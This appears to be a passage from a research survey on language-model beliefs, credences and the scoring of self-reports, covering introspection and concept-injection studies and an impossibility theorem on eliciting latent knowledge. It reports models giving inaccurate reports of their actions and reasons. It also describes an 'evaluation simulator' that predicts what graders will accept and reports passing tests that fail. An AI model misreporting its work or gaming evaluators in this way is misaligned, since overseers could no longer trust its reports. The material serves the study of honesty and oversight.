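This account explains unfinished reasoning well, but it does not cover the two developers. Their messages differ in tone and divide the worlds in the same way, so if beliefs vary only with the question, the answers should agree. A defender could count differently worded questions as different questions, but would then need a rule for which wordings matter, which is the same problem fragmentation had.

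Both accounts concern conflicts over a single proposition, but some answers only seem to conflict because they express different propositions. A model might answer "Do all tests pass?" with yes after a run of the unit tests and no before a release. If "all" covers different tests each time, the answers have different topic situations and can both be true. A grader can check by asking, "Does every test in the full suite pass on the current version?" in both settings. If the answers now agree, the difference in topic probably explains the earlier disagreement, though the more explicit wording might also have prompted the model to use information it had neglected before.

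### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Whether answers to different prompts come from one belief is partly an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder suppose that a model has a hidden number z between 0 and 1 for each case, and test how well z predicts its answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases gave a patient's details, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The social cases gave the transcript of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to identify hidden enemies, and the question was whether a particular player was one. The scientific cases gave the materials for two conditions of a survey experiment, and the question was whether the first would produce a higher average result.

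Sixteen prompts asked about each case:

- One requested a probability as a number, and two asked the model to choose from five levels of likelihood.
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Four asked for a decision under a stated rule, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%".
- Four offered a bet.
- Four stated how much worse it would be to miss a true case than to raise a false alarm.

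The last three groups match. Anyone who maximises expected value should make the same decision whether the threshold is 20%, a bet wins four points or loses one, or a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder allow only simple links between z and the answers. A stated probability varies randomly around z. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes must rise with z according to the formula

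logit Pr(yes) = β [logit(z) − logit(τ)], where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)) and β > 0

Here τ is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and β measures how sharply the model switches from no to yes as z rises past τ. If τ is 0.2 and β is 4, the model answers yes 4% of the time when z is 0.1 and 90% of the time when z is 0.3. If β is 1, the figures are 31% and 63%, so z is a much weaker predictor of the model's answer.

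After fitting these curves on some of the cases, they inferred z for new cases from a model's three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the model's thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Giving each case a second hidden number, or letting the curves take more complicated shapes, made almost no difference.

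The predictions also carried over to new settings. Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on two of the three matched kinds of decision and tested them on the third. They did the same with the three domains, then held out a kind of decision and a domain together. The predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the best models' decisions, but they lost much more accuracy for weaker models.

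Weaker models also reacted to how a prompt described the stakes. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision, while the strongest model switched decisions close to the threshold the instructions implied. For the best models, the probability a model stated when asked had, alone, more than 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined.

### Whether reasoning changes the belief

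Each of the sixteen prompts presented the case from scratch, so if beliefs belong to instances, the fit shows that separate instances of a capable model tend to agree. It does not show whether an instance can come to differ from the others. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without asking them to settle on a number. They sampled five lines of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times after each, giving 750 answers per model in each domain.

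Answers that followed the same line of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different ones, and the line of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation within a case. In another test, with twenty lines per case, answers given after one line of reasoning helped to predict what the model did after another, but answers from the same line usually predicted it better, sometimes much better.

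A model's weights and the text of a particular conversation both affect its answers. An interpretationist can say that instances begin with similar beliefs and diverge as they think. But the effect could be shallow. If the reasoning ends with the remark that Jamie's votes look suspicious, a high number is the natural continuation, whether or not the model has weighed anything.

### What a good fit shows

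The results for the strongest models count against the view that z is not a credence but only a measure of how much a patient resembles a typical kidney patient. Such a measure would also rise and fall with a model's decisions, but it would not explain why these models start accepting a four-to-one bet at about 0.2 and a nineteen-to-one bet at about 0.05.

The larger limitation is that every case is a single yes-or-no question. One number specifies the whole probability distribution over two answers, so the study cannot test how credences in different propositions fit together. In one of the Werewolf games, two of the eight players are werewolves. If the focal player knows that he is the doctor and that a dead player was a villager, his credences that each of the other six is a werewolf should add up to 2. Smolin and Wilder asked about one target player per case, so a model could pass their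 test for every player separately and still give credences that add up to 3.

For the same reason, the study cannot establish how finely to divide beliefs. It measures the model's attitude to a proposition it is given, so the question of whether "I changed auth.py" and "I added a null check" express one belief or two does not arise. The sixteen prompts also varied the decision but hardly varied the manner of asking. None of them gave the model a character to play, so a good fit across them does not show whether z would persist after a change of persona or a switch from terse to chatty writing.

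### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy proves that, in some circumstances, a model that imitates its training text perfectly must answer differently in different styles. Suppose two authors each wrote half the text. One always asserts that the library function never returns a missing value, and writes tersely 80% of the time. The other always denies it, and writes chattily 80% of the time.

1. Terse passages by the first author make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the text, and terse passages by the second make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
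2. Given a terse passage, the probability that the first author wrote it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.
3. A perfect imitator therefore gives the assertion a probability of 0.8 after a terse question. By the same calculation, it gives it 0.2 after a chatty one.
4. If we treat these numbers as credences in the assertion, a bettor can buy a one-dollar ticket on it for 20 cents in the chatty conversation and sell one for 80 cents in the terse conversation. The payouts cancel whatever the function does, and the bettor keeps 60 cents.

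In general, if each author uses their favoured style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the imitator's two credences are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the guaranteed profit is ρ. If we limit the total stake to one ticket, as in the measure of incoherence used for stock forecasts, the bettor trades half a ticket each way and makes ρ/2, here 30 cents. Each credence would also have to move by ρ/2 to reach 0.5. More text or a larger model would not reduce the profit, because the imitator is already perfect.

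One could reply that the imitator has made no mistake, because style is evidence about who is writing and ignoring it would make the imitation worse. Dragonevskiy accepts this and locates the problem in how people use the model. A developer who asks a question chooses the style freely, and a chatty style does not change the function. Whoever deploys the model can therefore say which changes of wording should not affect the answer, but the training did not include that information.

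Both sides are right, but about different propositions. The imitator's 0.8 is a sound probability that the writer of a terse passage will make the assertion, and its 0.2 is also sound for the writer of a chatty passage. Nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against those two credences, because they concern different writers. They are incoherent only if someone reads both as credences about what the function does.

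Some features of a prompt are relevant to what the model should believe. If people who paste in an error log usually do have a bug, the log is evidence of a bug, and the model should take it into account. An evaluator has to decide which differences between prompts are evidence about the subject and which only reflect who is asking. Asking in French instead of English seems irrelevant to an arithmetic question, but it may change which president a question about "the president" refers to.

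Dragonevskiy's claim that only a training signal that compares answers across contexts can remove the defect seems too strong. Further training could ask questions with known answers in randomly chosen styles and grade the model's credences with a proper scoring rule. Style would then carry no information about the truth, so the model would get its best expected score by ignoring style, even though the training never compares two answers directly.

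The example also bears on who has the belief. The figure of 0.8 reflects uncertainty about which author to imitate. Neither author has that credence, since both are certain. Once the imitator has written an answer, the uncertainty is gone, because only one of the authors would have given that answer. In a fifth of terse conversations, it will write the second author's answer and then continue as the second author. Someone who read only the later part of such a conversation would find a firm and consistent opinion that exists only because of one random draw.

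### Beliefs in a growing conversation

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model had to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, as in Twenty Questions. The researchers asked the model about the target afterwards and treated each reply as its belief at that point in the game. By this measure, the target shifted as the game went on. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the reply may show only what the model favours once someone asks. The extra question is new input and can change the probabilities, so the replies could shift even if the model held no earlier belief about the target. A perfect imitator of two authors would behave this way, committing to neither until it wrote something.

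*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. The models' choices of tools in practical tasks shifted in line with their stated beliefs, which is some evidence that the change was not only verbal.

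A model can reasonably change its answer when the conversation gives it a reason to. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) separates good changes from bad ones by using small artificial problems, such as finding a fault in a circuit. These problems have so few possible solutions that a program can calculate, after every turn, which ones the evidence still allows. A model can fail by giving up a conclusion that still stands, by keeping one that the evidence has ruled out, or by reacting to irrelevant remarks. Models without special training made severe errors of these kinds.

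A model can also look inconsistent because it cannot solve a problem and gives one wrong answer early in a conversation and another later. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoid this by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so they test only whether the model keeps its choice as the text grows. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also increased logical failures, so a model can hold a view more consistently without reasoning from it any better.

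Irrelevant invented statements can make a model stop accepting a fact that it had accepted before. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on facts about cities, medicines and words. When a hundred invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", came before the question, the rate of such changes reached 36.3%. Statements from well-known fiction, such as the location of SpongeBob's home town, had a much smaller effect.

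Dies and colleagues also ran a version on the models' internal states. They trained a probe to separate true statements from the rest, then retrained it with the invented statements labelled as true. The new probe rejected up to 32.7% of the truths that the old one had accepted. This tests stability differently, because the model's states for the real facts stayed the same and only the probe changed. The result suggests that models represent unfamiliar inventions in much the same way as facts, but it does not show that any model changed its beliefs.

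### Whether internal states stay put

If a belief belongs to the whole model, we might hope to find an internal state that marks the same propositions as true in every conversation. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report somewhat encouraging results in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, where they tested models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief-like representations: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence. Training probes on varied material produced directions that worked across subjects, which supports uniformity. Pushing the models' internal states along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did, as the use condition requires.

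A model's representation of truth may be uniform across subjects and still change over a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer filled in, and trained a classifier on its internal states as it read "Yes" or "No". When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model began giving reversed answers, their first classifier labelled false answers as true. It had apparently learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training, so that the classifier had to identify the true answer whether or not the model was reversing its answers.

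They then replayed two existing conversations to the model. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The improved classifier still worked on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. On questions about the topic of the conversation, its results reversed, and it classified false answers as true. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the same reversal occurred when the researchers held a similar one with Gemma itself. A science fiction story about people living inside the sun had very little effect, perhaps because it didn't require the model to play a part. The effect was somewhat weaker in a smaller Gemma model and almost absent in the smallest one they tried.

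General knowledge therefore seemed to belong to the model, at least in these few conversations, while the model's view of the topic depended on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. Within a single instance, the internal representation flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. They think this fits role-play better than a change of belief. If the flips did count as changes of belief, the believer would have to be something smaller than the instance, such as a persona, and one conversation would contain two believers that alternate.

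Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from more superficial roles, and they cite evidence that roles leave more of the model unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that models convincingly playing historical figures mostly kept their usual internal representation of what is true. Models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training showed wider changes, which also affected their reasoning. Just as an actor can play a doctor who believes in bloodletting without believing in it, a model may be able to play Charles Darwin without adopting his beliefs. To tell a role from a change of belief, a grader would have to look beyond the words of the answer, for example by checking whether the model still uses the modern view to solve a practical problem.

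## Scoring what a model says about itself

A grader can check "I added a null check" by looking for the edit in the session record. "I am 90% sure that all tests pass" is harder to check. It might be true because about nine in ten such claims by the agent turn out right, or because the agent has an internal state that corresponds to a credence of 0.9. The table sorts self-reports by what would make them true, whatever "I" refers to.

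| Self-report | What would make it true | Situation it is about | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: "I am 90% sure that all tests pass" | A 90% success rate on similar claims, or an internal state that corresponds to 90% | The occasions when the model made such claims, or its state while answering | Compare the figures with outcomes, or with decisions and internal states |
| Reasons: "I chose this fix because it was the safest" | Safety led the agent to choose the fix | The choice | Change how safe the fix is and see whether the choice changes |
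| Actions: "I added a null check" | The agent made the edit | The session | Read the session log |
| Experience: "I enjoyed fixing this bug" | The agent felt enjoyment | The agent's inner life during the session, if it had one | No agreed method |

Reports of actions are the easiest to score, but they can still be inaccurate, as Yang and colleagues found with coding agents. A log can show that the agent edited auth.py, but "I fixed the login bug" is also a claim about the login page, so the grader has to load that page too.

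### Confidence and outcomes

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on average without indicating which of its answers are right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. A 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man had each written one. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. The boy wrote the most formal answer. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from sessions that gave the models no information about where the answers came from, and the correlations pool four versions of the task.

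| Model | Correct matches | Mean stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equalled its accuracy, but the model was no more confident in its correct matches than in its wrong ones. Someone who sent only its least confident answers for human review would catch no more errors than by choosing answers at random. With Grok 4.5 or GPT-4o, they would tend to review the wrong ones.

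But the study used only three texts. If a model is most confident about one misleading text, its correlation will be negative even if its confidence is reliable on other material. Lee presents the results as a case study of how stated confidence can fail, and does not estimate how often it does.

### Confidence and decisions

If "I am 90% sure" is about an internal state, that state should also affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four answer options. They measured a model's confidence in its chosen answer from its token probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They also asked the model, in a separate pass, to rate how likely its answer was to be correct. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option,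 declining to answer.

GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence, measured from token probabilities, predicted which questions it declined far better than their difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal states of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its states over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference. The unaltered model declined 28.2% of new questions. It declined 66.5% when they subtracted the difference from its states at full strength, and 7.0% when they added it. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the difference subtracted and 53.7% with it added, so the added confidence led the model to answer more questions without improving its accuracy.

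This is good evidence that an internal state controls whether the model declines, but weaker evidence that the state is a credence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the difference they extracted may be partly a signal to decline. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from declining to the real answers, but "confidence in declining" is just the probability of choosing to decline, so this explanation nearly restates the effect.

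The confidence that models stated in words separated right answers from wrong ones less well than confidence computed from token probabilities, and the two measures correlated only weakly (about 0.3 to 0.4). But in all four models, each measure helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even when the other was already known. A grader interested only in accuracy would discard stated confidence and lose this separate information about what the model will do.

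### Stated beliefs in clinical decisions

Comparing reports with decisions normally requires knowing what the decision maker wants. A doctor who believes that a patient has a 20% risk of heart disease might order treatment or not, depending on how bad a missed case would be. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that avoid this problem. They asked a model for the probability p that a patient was ill and, in a separate conversation, whether it would diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The tests check for two consequences that should follow if p is the belief behind the decision.

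1. Once we know p, the decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. The evidence affects the decision only through the belief, so the decision contains no further information about the illness.
2. As p rises, decisions should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Let q_a(p) be the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model takes action a. It must be possible to give each action a number d_a, its value if the patient is ill minus its value if not, so that Σ_a q_a(p) d_a rises whenever a higher p changes the mix of decisions.

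Suppose a model reports a 30% risk of an illness for each of 100 patients. It then diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, 20 of whom have it, and rules it out in the other 60, 10 of whom have it. The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the illness is present in 50% of the patients the model diagnosed and only about 17% of the rest, so the model's decisions used information that it left out of its reports.

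Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. Llama's failures were the largest. Its decisions improved predictions of illness by 15% on average, compared with 5 to 6% for the others. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

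They prove that a model passes both tests if and only if its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who holds the stated probabilities as beliefs. This does not show that the model is such an agent, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

Small failures could also have harmless causes. If a model rounds both 27% and 33% to 30% in its reports, its decisions may still reflect the difference. The report and the decision also come from separate conversations, so they may come from separate believers.

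### Stated reasons

A report that safety was the reason for a choice implies that the choice might have been different if the safety considerations had been different. Researchers can test such a claim directly when they control the cause of the choice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct answer to every example question was listed first. Models then tended to choose the first answer to a new question, but they generally gave other reasons for it.

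When the researchers have not planted the cause, they have to infer it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software tools and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, with a level of low, medium or high. From a model's choices in 400 problems, they estimated a weight β_f for each attribute f, using the formula

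logit Pr(choose A) = β_0 + Σ_f β_f d_f

where d_f is the number of levels by which A is better than B on that attribute. The inferred driver of a choice is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted option. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety 1.6, so safety is the driver.

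The formula predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems, across four families of models with and without extended reasoning. The attribute that a model named as its reason matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of cases where the two largest contributions were most similar, and in 11% of cases where one contribution was clearly the largest.

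Freedman and Toni then looked at 314 mismatches and deleted one attribute at a time. Deleting the inferred driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, while deleting the stated reason changed it in 36%. The attribute the model named was therefore often a reason for the choice, though usually not the main one. A grader may count "safety mattered" as true and "safety mattered most" as false. Deletion can also miss reasons, because when either of two attributes is enough to produce the choice, deleting one doesn't change it.

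An explanation can also be correct without showing any self-knowledge. After each session, Lee revealed who had written the texts and asked the model to explain its matches. DeepSeek V4, the least accurate and most confident model, used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Lee concludes that such explanations are plausible text rather than a record of how the model judged. But DeepSeek may well have been right that it relied on stereotypes, which would explain its low score. Even so, anyone who saw its matches and the correct answers could have given the same explanation.

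### Whether a model predicts itself better than an observer can

To test for self-knowledge, researchers need to compare a model's self-reports with the predictions of an outside observer that has the same evidence. If another model can predict the first model's behaviour or internal states equally well, the first model's reports may be accurate, but they are not evidence of privileged access, meaning access to its own states that others lack. A grader could get the same information by asking the other model.

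Binder and colleagues used this control in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the first model could have done this by silently working out its answer and then describing it. No outsider can do that, but doing so does not require the model to monitor its own states.

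Other apparent successes disappeared when researchers compared the model with an outside observer. In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could tell its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked other models to judge the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. Models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the models' reports followed the style of the sentence instead of the actual temperature.

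An observer may need very little information to predict a model's internal states better than the model does. In an earlier study, models had to predict how strongly their internal states favoured a fact they had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt named Rome instead. They chose from three levels, and Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the codes that words like "France" and "Rome" have before the model processes them in context, and it was right 57% of the time.

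*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment that no one could pass by reading only the text of the conversation. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's internal states while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its states for a control text. Adding the difference to the model's states in a new conversation "injects" the concept without changing the prompt. Lindsey told models that such injections might occur and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

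In a second experiment, on actions, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into Claude's reply. Claude normally called the word an accident afterwards, but when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier states, Claude accepted the word as intended. Lindsey could not have checked this report against a log, because the log would show Claude saying "bread" both times.

Researchers have since studied what the models are detecting. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can notice an injection without being able to identify the concept. Singh and colleagues suspected that models notice only that something is odd, so they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in these trials. Even when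 the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* warns that injections can also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reduces this problem by asking the model where in the text the injection occurred, since a tendency to say yes would not reveal the position. The study concludes that the model processes information about its internal state and regulates how it reports that information. But a model could also locate an injection by noticing where something odd happened, so identifying the correct position does not fully answer Singh and colleagues' objection.

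A report's score can depend on exactly what it claims. "Something about my current state is unusual" may be true whether or not there was an injection, but "someone altered my internal states" is true only if there was one. Claude also added details, for example that an injected thought seemed "overly intense". Lindsey could not verify such details and warns that Claude may have made them up, so a grader should not give credit for them just because the rest of the report is right.

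### Reports of experience

There is no agreed way to check whether a model enjoyed fixing a bug. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long suggested an indirect, three-step approach. They thought that models' statements about their feelings were worthless as evidence at the time, partly because models learn to repeat what people say about their own lives and minds.

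1. Train a model to answer many questions about itself that researchers can check, while limiting any training that rewards particular answers about experience.
2. Ask about states that researchers cannot check, such as pain or desire. The hope is that the model has learned to examine itself in general and will use that ability here.
3. Test whether the answers stay the same across contexts, across similar models and under pressure, and whether the model's internal states support them.

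One objection is that the checkable questions may differ too much from the uncheckable ones. A model could learn to report its knowledge and habits without gaining access to its experiences, if it has any. The third step may not reveal this, because a model could consistently imitate human descriptions of pain. Removing those descriptions from its training data would make imitation less likely, but the model might then lack the words to describe an experience it did have.

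If a model correctly reports that a concept is active inside it, this does not show that having the concept active feels like anything. Lindsey says that the injection experiments do not address subjective experience.

Later work supports the first step more than the second. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported the weights accurately, which they could not have done by guessing what people usually care about. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, models can also learn to report injections of concepts they did not see in training. But this is transfer between checkable questions of the same kind, and Binder and colleagues failed to extend self-prediction to more complex tasks.

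When a model is tested may also matter. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that during training, faithful self-reports lagged far behind good decisions and then appeared suddenly. A researcher who tested a model too early could wrongly conclude that this kind of training does not work.

### Asserting what one does not believe

A report can be true in every part and still be one that no sincere speaker would make. An agent might report, "All tests pass, but I don't believe that they do." Both halves could be true, since the agent's beliefs don't determine whether the tests pass. If they are, a grader who scored them separately would give full marks. The sentence would also pass a coherence test, because it is true in some possible worlds. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that sentences of this form are still absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that by asserting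 the first half, the speaker claims to believe it, and then denies believing it in the second.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise the absurdity of sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". They built the sentences from 200 propositions and asked whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say them. Models generally accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was only reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and by 40 with it off. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

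Models may get these answers right without thinking about what Robin believes. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked models how likely Robin was to say the sentence in each. Separately, they told the models that Robin had said it and asked which situations she might be in. With reasoning on, the models accepted 27 to 58% of the situations in which they had earlier rated that Robin would not say it, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of their reasoning, which suggests they applied a learned rule about the paradox.

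Every question was about Robin, so the study does not show whether models assert things they themselves do not believe. Chatbots sometimes produce a version of Moore's sentence, such as saying that Paris is the capital of France and adding that, as language models, they have no beliefs. This sounds less absurd than Robin's remark, perhaps because people hear the first half as information the system is passing on, like a line Robin reads from a worksheet.

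### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty and truthfulness separately. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, so y is an honest answer to a question about Y if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

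where Pr_A gives the agent's own probabilities and o is what it has observed. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can therefore be honest and wrong.

By this definition, the honest answer can depend on how finely a question divides the outcomes. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the full test suite passing, 0.3 to the unit tests passing while something else fails, and 0.3 to a unit test failing. If a developer asks which of the three happened, the honest answer is that the full suite passed. But if the developer asks whether the full suite passed, the honest answer is no, because the agent assigns 0.6 to it not passing. A grader of honesty has to specify how finely the question divides the outcomes, or ask for credences instead.

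Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the truth. This suggests that rewarding true answers could produce honesty, but developers can only reward answers they judge to be true. An agent can learn to predict those judgements instead of reporting its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

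Suppose developers train a coding agent to answer the question "Does the full suite pass?" but check its answers by running only the unit tests. Throughout training, the unit tests pass exactly when the full suite does. Suppose also that the agent knows the result of the full suite.

| | Unit tests | Full suite | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Pass | Pass | Yes | Yes |
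| During training | Fail | Fail | No | No |
| After training | Pass | Fail | No | Yes |

Both agents earn full reward in training, so developers cannot use the rewards to select the honest one. The impossibility theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training may then produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, a second theorem shows that every agent that earns the highest reward is an evaluation simulator, because an honest answer loses reward whenever the evaluator is predictably wrong.

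The first theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. Its main assumption is that training does not favour any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training methods have biases, which might favour honest agents or simulators. Developers could also use evidence other than behaviour, such as the agent's internal states, though they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs from those states.

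The framework also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that each question refers clearly to one of them. That assumption rules out any dispute about which tests "all tests" covers. The second theorem further requires that the best answers depend on the circumstances and that answers affect only the reward.

Proper scoring rules do not remove the difficulty, because Friedl and colleagues are concerned with what an agent does when nobody is scoring it. Their theorems cover plain answers, but similar reasoning seems to apply to credences. An agent trained with the Brier score against the developers' verdicts could learn to predict those verdicts, and it would look perfectly calibrated until the verdicts differed from the facts.

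The same problem affects Perez and Long's proposal. Training on checkable self-reports rewards a model equally for examining its own states and for predicting which answers researchers will mark as correct. These two methods could produce different answers to questions about pain, where no researcher knows the correct answer. It is also unclear whether a model's picture of the world contains anything that corresponds to the word "pain". If it does not, the model has no probabilities for the possible answers, and the definition of honesty does not identify any of them as the honest one.
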